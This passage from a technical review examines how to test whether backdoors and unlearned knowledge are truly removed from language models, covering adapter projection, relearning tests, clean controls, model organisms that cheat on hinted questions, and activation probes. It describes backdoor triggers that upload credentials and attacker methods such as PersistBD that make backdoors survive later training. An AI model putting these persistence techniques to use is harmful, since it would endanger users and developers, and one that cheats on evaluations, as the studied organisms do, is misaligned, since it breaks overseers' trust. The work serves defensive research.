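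NEEDLE, which Kim and colleagues had tested on Gemma-3-4B with good results, did not even suppress this backdoor. Before any retraining, the trigger still worked on 58.3% of prompts. NEEDLE protects directions that the model needs for ordinary answers. A rank-8 adapter has only eight directions at each place where it changes the model, and Fu and Gao found that the trigger's main direction overlapped heavily with the one used for ordinary answers. Protecting the direction used for ordinary answers therefore left about 55% of the trigger's signal along its main direction.

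### Why the backdoor returns so quickly

An adapter computes its correction with two matrices, A and B. A reduces the input z to a short list of numbers, a = Az, and B turns that list into a change in the layer's output. In a poisoned adapter, the trigger alters the list, and B turns that alteration into a shift in the output towards the payload. The rank-1 projection changes only B, so A still responds to the trigger as before.

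Suppose someone now continues to train this adapter on poisoned examples. The model gives the payload a low probability, so its loss is high, and writing along u again would lower it. The gradient g, which describes how the loss changes with the layer's output, therefore has a component along u. The gradient for B depends on both g and a. Its component along u is

β × average of (u · g)aᵀ

where β is the adapter's fixed scaling factor. The average is taken over the poisoned examples, and since A still produces a distinctive list when the trigger is present, it isn't zero. The first update starts to put back what the projection took out. Blocking this route would mean altering A as well, so that the trigger no longer changes the list.

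Fu and Gao measured the gradient at 168 places and found that, on average, 3.5% of its energy (its squared size) lay along u, 31 times the share expected for a random direction. The gradient had some component along u at all 168 places, but this is weak evidence because almost any gradient has some component along almost any direction. Fu and Gao did not report the same measurement for a clean adapter learning the backdoor for the first time, so some of the concentration along u may be normal.

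This explanation applies to further training of the old adapter, but not to the results in the table, because merging the adapter into the base model left no separate A or B to train. Fu and Gao attribute the backdoor's fast return in those results to what the projection left behind. After the projection, the trigger still had 58% of its original effect on the adapter's output, which was too little to produce the payload but gave the new adapter something to build on.

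### What six rounds of projection removed

If the leftover effect is responsible for the backdoor's return, removing more of it should slow that return. Fu and Gao repeated the projection up to six times. In each round, they found and removed a new direction for B and another for A, both at right angles to the earlier ones.

| Rounds | Trigger's remaining effect | First-epoch loss | ASR after epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
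|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 0.424 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 37% | 0.883 | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 28% | 1.236 | 75% | 100% |
| 4 | 23% | 1.558 | 42% | 100% |
| 5 | 17% | 1.770 | 8% | 100% |
| 6 | 12% | 1.978 | 0% | 100% |

ASR before retraining is already zero after one round, so it can't distinguish the first row from the last, but retraining can. By round six, the treated model no longer had any advantage over the base model in ASR after retraining, but its loss was still 0.29 lower. Several models without a working backdoor, including versions of the poisoned adapter with its directions scrambled, had losses between 2.21 and 2.37. The treated model's loss of 1.978 is clearly below that range, so a little of the backdoor probably survived.

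The head start depended on the direction of the adapter's remaining changes. When Fu and Gao scrambled the poisoned adapter's B by rotating or shuffling it, without changing its size, the head start disappeared. This also rules out the simpler explanation that each round reduces the head start only by shrinking the adapter.

Six rounds also reduced the size of B by about two-thirds and left the model with a perplexity of 24.06 on ordinary answers. An adapter trained on benign examples alone gave 6.12, while setting B to zero, which is equivalent to discarding the adapter, gave 24.59. By this measure, the six rounds removed almost all of the adapter's useful training. Discarding the adapter would have resulted in about the same perplexity and removed the backdoor completely.

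Most of these experiments used a model with half a billion parameters and only 12 test prompts, which were also used to find the directions. A score of 0 out of 12 is compatible with a true rate as high as 26%. The difference between 0 and 12 successes is too large to be chance, but intermediate scores are uncertain. Fu and Gao repeated some of the comparisons with 50 prompts and three random seeds, and after one epoch the treated model again scored 100% and the base model 0%.

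The evidence from larger models lacks part of the control, because Fu and Gao did not report how often the untouched base models wrote the payload after one epoch. Treated versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B returned to 100% within that epoch. For the 1.5B model, the first-epoch loss was 0.017, compared with 2.461 for its base, which is strong evidence of a head start. The missing base rates matter more for InternLM2.5-1.8B, which still reached 100% after one epoch under a stronger projection. Its loss had risen from 0.160 to 1.629, compared with 2.615 for the base. Some head start evidently remained, but the 100% could reflect a good deal of new learning.

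### Slow relearning without removal

The benign adapter in the first table never had a backdoor, yet it took longer than the base model to acquire one from the poisoned examples. Its ASR after two epochs was 41.7% (5 of 12 prompts), and a repeat with 50 prompts and three seeds gave 42%.

The adapter had learned to answer technical questions with short, ordinary commands. The poisoned examples demanded a malicious command instead, so training had to overcome a habit that the base model didn't have. Fu and Gao express this with a first-order approximation:

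poison loss with the benign adapter ≈ poison loss of the base model + ⟨G, ΔW⟩

Here ΔW is the change that the benign adapter makes to the weights, G is the gradient of the loss on poisoned examples, and the brackets mean the inner product. If the inner product is positive, benign training has moved the weights in a direction that makes the payload less likely.

They tested the explanation by rotating the adapter's output directions at random. This preserved the size of ΔW and all its singular values (the strengths of its separate directions) but destroyed what the adapter had learned. ASR after two epochs rose to 100%, and the first-epoch loss fell from 3.020 to 2.309, close to that of the base model. The resistance therefore came from the content of the benign training, and it also depended on the amount. Fifty benign examples gave no protection in the second epoch, 100 lowered ASR to 66.7%,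 and 5,000 lowered it to 33.3%. All of these models had learned the backdoor completely by the third epoch.

So a treatment can make a backdoor slow to return without removing any more of it. Two repairs that Fu and Gao designed show this most clearly. The first, dual-subspace erasure, removes six of the adapter's eight directions from both A and B in a single step. The second removes the same six and replaces them with directions from a benign adapter. The table gives results for 50 prompts and three seeds.

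| Starting model | First-epoch loss | ASR after epoch 1 | After epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched base model | 2.266 | 0% | 100% |
| Six directions removed | 1.976 | 0% | 100% |
| Six directions removed, benign ones added | 2.631 | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Benign adapter | 3.009 | 0% | 42.0% |

Both repairs removed the same directions from the poisoned adapter, so the difference in the second epoch must come from what the second repair added. The second repair's result is almost the same as the benign adapter's. The addition is useful protection against someone who tries to reinstall the backdoor with a few examples, but the difference isn't evidence that the second repair removed the backdoor more thoroughly.

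The same ambiguity affects unlearning methods designed to resist tampering, such as those of Xiao and colleagues and of Qian and colleagues. These methods can make dangerous knowledge harder to recover, which may be all a developer wants, but the attacker who planted a backdoor can use it without retraining the model.

A tester can look for general resistance by teaching the treated model and the clean control a second, unrelated backdoor. If the treated model learns the new one just as slowly, its slowness says little about the old one. Subtracting the two advantages would correct for the resistance:

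adjusted advantage = advantage on the old backdoor − advantage on the new backdoor

The new backdoor should be about as hard to learn as the old one, with a trigger of similar length and a payload of the same kind. Otherwise the difference between the two test results would partly reflect how hard each backdoor is to learn.

### Choosing the clean control

The benign adapter also complicates the choice of control, because the result depends on which control the tester uses. After two epochs, the model treated with the rank-1 projection had no advantage over the untouched base model but a 58-point advantage over the benign adapter.

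The poisoned adapter learned from 1,000 ordinary instructions as well as 50 poisoned ones. A comparison model that never had the backdoor should have had the ordinary training too, which favours using the benign adapter. But the projection can also damage what an adapter learned from ordinary instructions. When Fu and Gao applied it to a benign adapter, the average reply grew from 56 characters to 119, most of the way back to the base model's 141. A treated model might therefore relearn the backdoor faster than a benign adapter simply because the projection removed resistance that came from ordinary training.

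The best control would therefore be a benign adapter put through the same projection. Fu and Gao built such a model but did not report training it on the five poisoned examples. The choice of control matters for their results after the second epoch but not after the first, when the base model and the benign adapter both scored 0%.

By the same reasoning, a tester studying another backdoor could make a control by repeating the original fine-tuning without the poisoned examples and then applying the removal method. The untreated base model can serve as a second control. If the model being tested relearns the backdoor faster than both controls learn it, some of the backdoor has probably survived. If it is faster than the fine-tuned control but no faster than the base model, the removal method may only have undone some of the harmless training.

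### Two claims of thorough removal

Two other papers from 2026 use retraining on poisoned data to argue that their methods remove backdoors thoroughly. Both work with models that process images, and neither reports a curve for a model that never had the backdoor.

*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called OrthoPurify, which starts from the change that fine-tuning made to each of the suspect model's weight matrices. The defender fine-tunes the original model for eight steps on 64 clean samples to estimate roughly what harmless training would have changed. Most of the main directions in the two sets of changes agree, but a few in the suspect model lie at a steep angle to all the harmless ones. OrthoPurify removes any direction with an angle above 50 degrees. In the main tests, which covered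 two models, two tasks and six attacks, it reduced the attack success rate to 0% every time.

Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 10 to 500 poisoned samples, comparing OrthoPurify with two pruning methods and no defence. The other models regained a high attack success rate with as few as 50 samples, while the OrthoPurify model relearned the backdoor more slowly. Yang and colleagues conclude that, after OrthoPurify, an attacker has to rebuild the backdoor from scratch.

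Only a clean model can show what learning the backdoor from scratch looks like. If the clean model's curve matched the OrthoPurify model's, the conclusion would be well supported. If the clean model's curve rose more slowly, some of the backdoor would have survived, and if it rose faster, OrthoPurify would have made the model resistant. Yang and colleagues already had suitable clean models, which they had fine-tuned for other experiments, and had applied OrthoPurify to some of them.

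The comparison with pruning is also weaker than it seems. One of the two pruning methods had left ASR at 51–60% on the two attacks, so its backdoors were still present. Only the other method, which had reduced ASR to between 0.6% and 3.7%, gives a fair example of a backdoor that disappeared and then returned.

OrthoPurify may leave behind something that a few poisoned examples can build on. When Yang and colleagues kept only the suspicious directions and discarded the rest of the fine-tuning, ASR was low. They infer that the backdoor also relies on directions that serve the ordinary task. OrthoPurify leaves those directions in place, which could make the backdoor easier to relearn even after the suspicious ones are removed.

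The other method is BI-BAU (blind inversion-backdoor adversarial unlearning). *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Zhu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning as complete when the treated model gives the same outputs as a clean model on both ordinary and triggered inputs. BI-BAU approximates this by generating altered images that set off the backdoor but still look like their true class, then training the model to label them correctly. Extra terms in the training objective push the weights away from their backdoored values while protecting those that matter for ordinary images.

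Zhu and colleagues tested whether the backdoor was gone by using an attack that Min and colleagues published in 2024. They fine-tuned each treated image classifier on one to five poisoned images and a small number of clean ones. Four earlier methods had brought ASR below 28% on average, but after this fine-tuning it rose to between 51% and 78%. With the better of two versions of BI-BAU, it rose to only 12.5%.

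Zhu and colleagues compared BI-BAU with an idealised repair, in which the defender has real triggered images and fine-tunes the backdoored model to label them correctly. ASR returned to 10% on average after this repair, and they take the similar averages as confirmation that BI-BAU removes backdoors almost completely. The results for individual attacks on the CIFAR-10 image set differ much more. Each cell gives ASR before and after the retraining.

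| Attack | Idealised repair | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|
| Refool | 2.6% → 70.8% | 1.4% → 11.6% |
| ISSBA | 0% → 26.1% | 2.1% → 7.0% |
| SIG | 0% → 0% | 0.5% → 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 0.5% → 2.6% | 9.9% → 20.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0% → 0% | 14.9% → 19.0% |
| Average of all ten attacks | 0.4% → 10.0% | 3.9% → 12.5% |

Refool and ISSBA account for nearly all of the idealised repair's average, while BI-BAU did worst on SIG and Narcissus, so the averages are close by coincidence. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder image set, ASR returned to an average of 4.2% after the idealised repair and 31.9% after the same version of BI-BAU, including 96.7% for SIG.

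Refool shows why the idealised repair can't replace a clean control. Its trigger resembles a reflection in glass, and two poisoned images were enough to restore it to 70.8%. The repair might only have suppressed the backdoor, or two images might teach any classifier to respond to such a trigger. In the second case, BI-BAU's 11.6% would be a sign of unusual resistance. Because the repaired model started out with the backdoor, its score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations.

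Zhu and colleagues state that clean models resist this attack strongly, but they give no scores for one. They needed clean models for another measure, which compares activations, so testing one would have required little extra work. When they used ordinary adversarial training without their additions, ASR on four attacks returned to an average of 65.7%, compared with 5.5% for the full method. Adversarial training by itself evidently doesn't make a classifier slow to relearn these triggers. The added terms might still slow relearning, and teaching the treated classifier an unrelated backdoor would help show whether they do.

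### How unlearning researchers made clean references

In unlearning, a clean reference usually requires another pretraining run, but two projects from 2025 went to the trouble of making one.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on what remained. The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing material. The models resisted as many as 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as long as models protected by existing methods applied after pretraining. Because the filtered models had seen little of the material, their slow learning suggests how slowly a model should relearn something that has really been removed.

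A model without the biology knowledge needed hundreds of millions of tokens to acquire it, which leaves plenty of room to detect a treated model that learns faster. The untouched base model in Fu and Gao's experiment learned the backdoor from five examples shown twice. A test for a simple backdoor therefore has to control the amount of training much more tightly than a test for unlearned knowledge.

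*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) tested whether training a model to imitate one that never learned an ability removes that ability. In small-scale experiments, the researchers trained an "oracle" that had never seen the unwanted material, then fine-tuned an ordinary model to imitate its outputs. Judged by behaviour, this is about as good as unlearning can get, yet a few steps of further fine-tuning brought the unwanted ability back. A student model trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned model recovered the ability much less easily. It had copied the behaviour but not the weights in which the ability was hidden.

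Starting from random weights takes a lot of compute. A method called UNDO reduces this by starting from a copy of the unlearned model. It adds noise to the copy's weights, then trains the copy to imitate the original unlearned model. More noise makes the unlearning harder to reverse, but the damage takes more training to repair. At UNDO's strongest setting, the resulting model was as robust as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, and training it took 60–80% of the compute.

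Distillation could supply a control for a backdoor that entered during pretraining, when no clean version of the model exists. A tester would train a fresh student on the suspect model's answers to ordinary prompts, then train both the student and the treated model on the same poisoned examples. The student is a valid control only if none of the ordinary prompts contains the trigger, because otherwise the suspect model would answer with the payload and the student would learn the backdoor from it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger can't fully rule this out, although a rare string is unlikely to appear by accident. The student should also be about as capable as the treated model, because a weaker one might learn the backdoor slowly for reasons unrelated to its lack of earlier exposure.

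## Does later training on other data bring a removed behaviour back?

A tester can avoid re-teaching a backdoor by leaving the payload out of the later training data. If that data contains only maths problems and the model starts uploading passwords whenever it reads a certain comment, the maths problems can't have taught it to do so, and the rule must already have been in the weights.

This kind of test also resembles what happens to models after release, because developers often build on models that others trained. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* gives the example of Composer 2, a programming model that Cursor made from the open model Kimi K2.5. Cursor continued the pretraining, briefly fine-tuned the model on example answers, and then used large-scale reinforcement learning. If the starting model contains a suppressed backdoor, ordinary further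 training like this could unintentionally restore it.

### Relearning from text without the answers

Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, fine-tuned unlearned models on text that was related to the forgotten material but didn't contain enough information to answer the test questions. In their clearest experiment, they made Llama-2-7B-Chat memorise an excerpt from a Harry Potter novel and then unlearn it. They then trained it on general facts about three of the characters, with nothing quoted from the excerpt. Finally, they gave it the first half of each of 15 short passages and scored how closely its continuation matched the real one, with 1 for a perfect match.

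The model scored 0.84 before unlearning. Gradient ascent lowered this to 0.19, and training on the character facts raised it again to 0.78. NPO lowered the score to 0.03, and the same training raised it to 0.72. A few facts about Ron Weasley don't reveal the wording of a particular paragraph, so the wording must have survived in the weights.

Their experiment on hazardous knowledge is harder to interpret. They used gradient ascent to unlearn this knowledge from Zephyr-7B, then trained the model on general paragraphs based on public articles. GPT-4 graded its answers to 70 WMDP questions from 1 to 10. The average score was 5.9 for the original model, 1.3 after unlearning and 6.2 after the further training. But the unlearned model's sample answer was close to gibberish, so part of the gain may have come from restored fluency.

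Hu and colleagues also reproduced the effect with lists of first names. They trained a model to recite lists in which "Anthony" was often followed by "Mark", then made it unlearn the male names until it never produced the pair. Finally, they trained it on lists that stopped at "Anthony". After 17 steps of this training, "Mark" returned in every test if the original lists had repeated the pair seven times. With three repetitions, "Mark" returned in 23% of tests, and with one it never did. Training on other text restored the pair less often, in 20% of tests with lists of women's names and 9% with gibberish.

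A backdoor's payload might return in the same way. If the payload is a command that begins with `curl`, a common tool for transferring data, training on ordinary programming examples could make the model more likely to write `curl`, and it might then add the attacker's address.

### Sentence form and topic

The experiments by Hu and colleagues suggest that a tester should retrain on text about the forgotten subject. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) argue that the form of the sentences matters more than their subject. They re-examined BLUR, an earlier benchmark in which text closer in topic had brought back more knowledge. The BLUR models were trained for one epoch on each dataset, so they received more updates from the larger datasets. When Yoon and colleagues gave every dataset the same number of updates and recorded the best score during training, most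 of the advantage of closer text disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler text worked about as well as descriptions of Harry Potter.

They then separated form from topic using a model that had learned about 200 invented authors and unlearned ten of them. The test questions gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. One relearning set asked other things about the same authors, such as where they were born. The other asked for full names in the same form as the test questions, but about authors the model had not been made to forget. To measure the likeness of two sentences, they used

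similarity = 1 − (character edits needed to turn one into the other ÷ length of the longer one)

The same-form questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test questions, compared with 0.23 for the same-author questions. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on the same-form questions brought the missing names back within a few updates, although none of those examples contained the names. Training on the same-author questions never brought them back, however long it lasted, even though some of those examples did contain the names.

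Yoon and colleagues traced this to stock wording, such as "The full name of the author is". Unlearning had reduced the probability of this wording by a larger proportion than that of the names themselves. Training on other authors restored the stock wording, and the names came back with it. When they paraphrased the questions in many ways before unlearning, the names no longer returned after 50 unlearning steps.

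The measure counts characters, so it is only a rough guide to sentence structure. But the experiment shows that a single relearning set can mislead, because a tester who used only the same-author questions would have found no recovery in a model that still contained the names.

### Unrelated tasks and rounded weights

*Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2027; first posted October 2025) tested twelve unlearning methods on WMDP's biology questions and sorted them into three families. The first pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones, as NPO does. The second scrambles the model's activations, as RMU does, and the third trains the model to decline to answer.

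Each unlearned model was fine-tuned in two separate ways. One used the forget set itself, for 100 steps of four examples. The other used an unrelated task, for 250 steps of 32 examples: school maths problems, film-review sentiment or judging whether one sentence follows from another. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, retraining on the forget set generally restored more knowledge than training on unrelated tasks, despite using a twentieth as many examples. Among methods not specially designed to resist retraining, those like NPO held up better against retraining on the forget set, while RMU held up better than NPO against training on unrelated tasks.

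The table shows percentage accuracy on the WMDP questions when Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B.

| | NPO | RMU |
|---|---|---|
| After unlearning | 36 | 32 |
| Then fine-tuned on maths problems | 60 | 32 |
| Then fine-tuned on sentence pairs | 70 | 35 |
| Then fine-tuned on film reviews | 53 | 36 |
| Then fine-tuned on the forget set | 69 | 79 |
| Weights rounded after unlearning | 36 | 29 |

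The sentence pairs contain no virology, so the rise from 36% to 70% after training on them can only come from knowledge the model still had. For NPO, they restored accuracy as effectively as the forget set did. A tester who trained only on unrelated tasks would have concluded that RMU had removed the knowledge, but training on the forget set raised the RMU model's accuracy to 79%. The forget set might have taught the model some of the answers, but 400 examples are unlikely to account for a gain of 47 points.

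NPO had also damaged the Qwen model so badly that it solved none of the maths problems in a separate test. Ordinary training may therefore have repaired the model generally, restoring the hazardous knowledge along with its other abilities. Later training could likewise bring back the backdoor behaviour in an agent whose attack success rate is zero only because its tool calls no longer work.

The last row of the table covers quantization, which involves no training. Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of values so that it can be stored with fewer bits, usually to make the model cheaper to run. If unlearning changed the weights only slightly, rounding may give many of them the same values they would have had without unlearning. Rounding uses no data, so it can't teach the model the behaviour again.

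Rounding the weights recovered nothing on WMDP, but the result was different on MUSE, a benchmark in which researchers first fine-tune a model on books and then unlearn them. When Fan and colleagues rounded the weights to four bits after unlearning with NPO, the model's score on the forgotten books rose from 2.1 to 30.3. With RMU, that score fell from 24.4 to 8.2, but the score on material the model was meant to keep also fell, from 59.6 to 25.8, so the drop is little evidence of forgetting. MUSE is the closer comparison because attackers usually install backdoors by fine-tuning. Rounding also takes little compute, so a tester might as well try it at several levels of precision and check performance on ordinary tasks at each.

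### Two misbehaving models and their treatments

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, applied both kinds of later training to unwanted behaviour. They built two model organisms, mainly from the open model GPT-OSS-20B. The first cheats on multiple-choice questions when the prompt contains a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion, a line of fake grading code or a system note. They trained it on 2,000 questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong option and an answer that followed the hint. They measured cheating on 200 new questions, each asked with and without a hint:

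exploit rate = questions that switch to the hinted wrong option ÷ questions answered correctly without the hint

The second organism has no specific trigger. He and colleagues fine-tuned it on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Training on such code is known to make models give harmful answers to unrelated questions. When they asked it eight open-ended questions 100 times each, GPT-4o-mini judged 29.5% of the answers misaligned.

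The simplest treatment was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on good answers. The cheating model was trained on 1,000 questions that contained misleading hints, paired with correct reasoning. No such targeted data existed for the insecure-code model, so it was trained on 500 general safety questions with answers written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two other treatments were gradient ascent and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

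Their own method, PEARL, extends GRPO. Ordinary safety training mostly changes the first few words of an answer, and once GRPO has made those words safe, the model rarely gets partway into a bad answer and so gets little practice at recovering from one. PEARL first collects bad answers from the untreated organism and cuts them off at random points. The model then has to continue some of these fragments as well as answer prompts from the beginning, and only the continuation earns a reward. Each continuation's score is

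advantage = (its reward − average reward in its group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

A group contains only continuations of the same starting text. This prevents prompts the model already handles well from drowning out the harder fragments.

After treatment, He and colleagues trained the models further, either on 6,000 maths and programming examples with worked reasoning or on the data that had created the fault. The table gives exploit rates for the cheating version of GPT-OSS-20B, averaged over three runs.

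| | After treatment | After 6,000 unrelated examples | After 500 original examples | After 2,000 original examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9% | 11.1% | 7.5% | 35.5% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 12.4% | 9.4% | 36.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 4.1% | 5.8% | 21.8% |

Unrelated training roughly doubled the exploit rate after each treatment, so PEARL's advantage in that column comes largely from its lower starting rate. These percentages reflect small counts. Out of about 115 eligible questions, switched answers per run rose from roughly two to five for PEARL and from roughly seven to twelve for SFT.

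### What the original model did

Ordinary models sometimes defer to a professor's supposed opinion, and GPT-OSS-20B already had an exploit rate of 26.1% before He and colleagues taught it to cheat. That training raised the rate to 70.3%, and all three treatments in the table then brought it far below the original 26.1%.

This makes "removed" an awkward description. A model that had lost only the planted habit would follow hints about 26% of the time. A model that follows them 2.0% of the time has learned to resist them, which is useful but could be hiding the planted habit. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% is ambiguous for the same reason. The planted habit may have been returning, or the model may have been losing some of its new resistance and drifting back towards its original behaviour. To distinguish these, He and colleagues would have needed to give a clean model the same treatment and the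 same unrelated training.

On the smaller Qwen3-4B, GRPO failed completely and left an exploit rate of 74.8%. Training on the 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples then reduced it to 5.2%, almost level with SFT at 4.5% and PEARL at 4.0%. The reasoning examples could therefore suppress cheating by themselves, so the low final rates are weak evidence of how thoroughly the earlier treatments had worked. The ranking also changed. SFT and PEARL were about equal after training on 500 of the original cheating examples, but SFT held up better after 2,000. He and colleagues attribute SFT's advantage to its data, which targeted the hints directly.

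The insecure-code model's broad misalignment did not return under unrelated training. In the model treated with SFT, the share of misaligned answers fell from 3.6% to 0.9%, and in the models given other treatments it stayed below 1%. This would be better evidence of removal if He and colleagues had also trained the untreated model on the reasoning examples. If its misalignment had faded too, the training could not have revealed any misalignment the treatments left behind.

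Retraining on insecure code did include a comparison with the untouched base model. After 18,000 examples (the original 6,000 shown three times), the base model gave misaligned answers 26.5% of the time, compared with 14.8% for the model treated with SFT and 1.7% for the model treated with a version of PEARL that began with a short round of SFT. The treated models did not relearn the misalignment more readily than the base model learned it. As with Fu and Gao's benign adapters, added resistance to retraining can explain this result whether or not any of the original fault remained.

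### What counts as similar data for an arbitrary trigger?

A tester can think of material related to hints or harmful advice because they have meanings, but a trigger such as a random string in a code comment has no subject or neighbouring facts to draw on. For such triggers, the unlearning results suggest choosing training data based on what the treatment changed. The names of the invented authors returned when training restored the stock wording that unlearning had suppressed. In the replication of *Sleeper Agents*, the backdoor returned when researchers trained their pirate-speaking models to speak normally again. In both cases, the data that brought the behaviour back undid a side effect of the treatment. If a treatment has made an agent terse or quick to refuse, a tester could train it on long answers or on complying with ordinary requests.

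*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency* offers a more exact definition of similarity, using the same kind of first-order approximation that Fu and Gao applied to benign adapters. If G_backdoor and G_benign are the gradients of the loss on poisoned and on harmless examples, then after one small training step on the harmless data, with learning rate η,

new backdoor loss ≈ old backdoor loss − η × (G_backdoor · G_benign)

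If the inner product is positive, training on the harmless data strengthens the backdoor, whatever the data's topic. Yoon and colleagues found a similar pattern in unlearning, where the gradients of same-form questions aligned much more closely with those of the forgotten questions. A tester who knows the trigger and payload could compute this product for many harmless datasets and retrain the model on the dataset with the largest value. The approximation holds only for small steps, so the tester would need to repeat the calculation as training proceeds.

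The researchers used the idea to study backdoors in software-engineering agents. The trigger was a comment containing "TEST MODE", and the payload was a command that uploads a credentials file to an attacker. They then trained the model as a developer unaware of the backdoor might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on successful programming sessions, followed by 150 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded fixing bugs. The ordinary backdoor initially worked every time. The table also includes a version prepared with their PersistBD method, which trains the backdoored model further before release to strengthen the backdoor and make its gradient compatible with harmless data.

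| Model and backdoor | ASR after fine-tuning | ASR after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, ordinary | 8% | 7% |
| 3B, PersistBD | 21% | 22% |
| 7B, ordinary | 20% | 20% |
| 7B, PersistBD | 74% | 76% |
| 30B, ordinary | 7% | 8% |
| 30B, PersistBD | 37% | 36% |

For the ordinary backdoors, the inner product was negative before the developer's training began, which fits the steep fall. PersistBD made it positive in all three models without using the developer's data. An attacker can also choose a trigger that helps the backdoor persist. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes P-Trojan, which the agent researchers adapted to find a trigger whose gradients align with those of harmless data. In an earlier version of their experiment, where some training data overlapped, attack success on the 7B model after fine-tuning was 40% with an ordinary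 trigger, 52% with a P-Trojan trigger, and 100% with a P-Trojan trigger combined with PersistBD. Ordinary training may therefore reinforce a trigger that looks arbitrary.

Reinforcement learning mostly left the backdoors as they were, but in that earlier version it raised one backdoor's success rate from 51% to 70% when the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the session. The training rewarded only bug fixes, and the payload never appeared without the trigger in 100 tests. The researchers do not identify the cause. The agent may have become better at writing valid tool calls, since they counted an attack only if the command was properly formed. A smaller rise in the 30B model, from 6 to 12 successes in 100, could easily be chance.

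Sharing a trigger type may be another form of similarity. When Huang and colleagues installed a second backdoor to disrupt the first, the original never persisted if both triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. Training on one trigger evidently affects how the model handles others of the same type. A tester could retrain a treated model on a harmless rule whose trigger is of the same type as the old one, then check whether the old trigger produces its payload again.

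Behaviours can also be linked without resembling each other. *Behavioral Couplings* (2026) studies models in which fine-tuning on one behaviour brings out a second that nobody targeted. When the researchers used NPO to unlearn the second behaviour beforehand, fine-tuning on the first no longer brought it out in any of their models. The test is demanding because they fine-tuned on the behaviour known to bring out the other. But they knew about the link in advance, and a defender with a suspect model generally won't know which behaviours are linked.

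### What a return proves

If a treated model sends credentials to the attacker's address after training on data that never mentioned it, the address was still in the weights. A tester hardly needs a control for a payload this specific, because a clean model would not produce that address by chance. The tester still needs a clean control for payloads such as refusing, following hints or writing insecure code. Even with a control, a tester can't tell from a partial return how much of the backdoor survived, since the training may have recovered only part of what was left.

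If the backdoor does not return, that is much weaker evidence. The tester may have chosen the wrong data, as with the same-author questions, or measured at the wrong time. In one of Hu and colleagues' experiments, recovery declined when relearning went beyond about 40 steps, so a single measurement at the end could have missed the recovery.

Harmless fine-tuning is also one of the most common ways to remove a backdoor, so the test can erase the backdoor it is meant to detect. The agent researchers trained their 7B model with the ordinary backdoor for another 3,100 updates on the same programming sessions, and attack success fell only from 20% to 17%. When they switched to sessions the model hadn't seen, a further 3,100 updates reduced it to 2%. If a treatment had left a weak backdoor, a tester using the second dataset might have erased it and then reported that the treatment had worked. Measuring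 the payload's probability every few updates would help because it could reveal a brief rise before the fall.

A company that already knows how it will further train a treated model can run that training and then test the trigger. This shows whether that particular training restores the backdoor, but not whether a customer's later fine-tuning on different data would.

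## Can probes of a model's activations show that a backdoor is gone?

A tester can retrain a model to try to bring a backdoor back. They can also examine the model's activations, without changing its weights, as it processes a prompt containing the trigger. If the trigger causes a change in the activations that it doesn't cause in a clean model, part of the backdoor has probably survived, even if the answer looks normal.

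### How a probe works

To train a linear probe, the tester runs labelled prompts through the model and records the activation h at one layer and one token. The tester then fits a list of weights w and a constant k so that

score = w · h + k

is high for prompts with one label and low for prompts with the other. A simpler method sets w to the average activation for one label minus the average for the other. The model's own weights don't change.

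An activation can contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can have more weights than training examples. Such a probe can fit almost any labels, even random ones, so only its performance on new prompts matters. Researchers often report this as AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random prompt with the first label higher than a random prompt with the second. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

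A high probe score shows that the activations contain the information, as it did for the Harry Potter model, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, argues that probes are valuable despite this criticism, because a safety filter only has to flag danger, not explain the mechanism. The criticism matters more for a claim that a backdoor has been removed, because that claim is about the mechanism.

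A low probe score is weak evidence that the information is gone, because a probe reads only the activations that a particular prompt produces. For example, reading answers from the intermediate layers of an RMU model worked little better than guessing, but brief fine-tuning brought the knowledge back. With a backdoor, there may be nothing to detect until the trigger is in the prompt, so probing a suspect model on ordinary prompts provides little evidence about a trigger nobody has found.

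### Trigger text, special treatment and payload

Suppose a tester wants to check a model treated for Fu and Gao's backdoor, whose trigger was the comment "/* cf_debug_mode */". The tester trains a probe to detect whether a prompt contains the comment, and it scores 100%. This seems alarming until the tester trains the same kind of probe on the untouched base model and gets 100% there too. Any language model has to represent the text it is processing, whether or not the text has a special meaning for it. The relevant quantity is

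probe excess = AUROC on the treated model − AUROC on the clean control

The excess here is zero, but it could not have been positive because the control already had a perfect score, so this probe can't show whether the treatment worked.

A more useful test is whether the model treats the trigger differently from other strings of the same kind. The tester could replace the trigger with each of 50 other code comments and rank all 51 by how far they shift the activations. In a clean model, the trigger should rank somewhere in the middle. If it causes by far the largest shift in the treated model, that model probably still treats the trigger differently. The other comments shouldn't closely resemble the trigger, because a backdoored model may also respond to similar comments.

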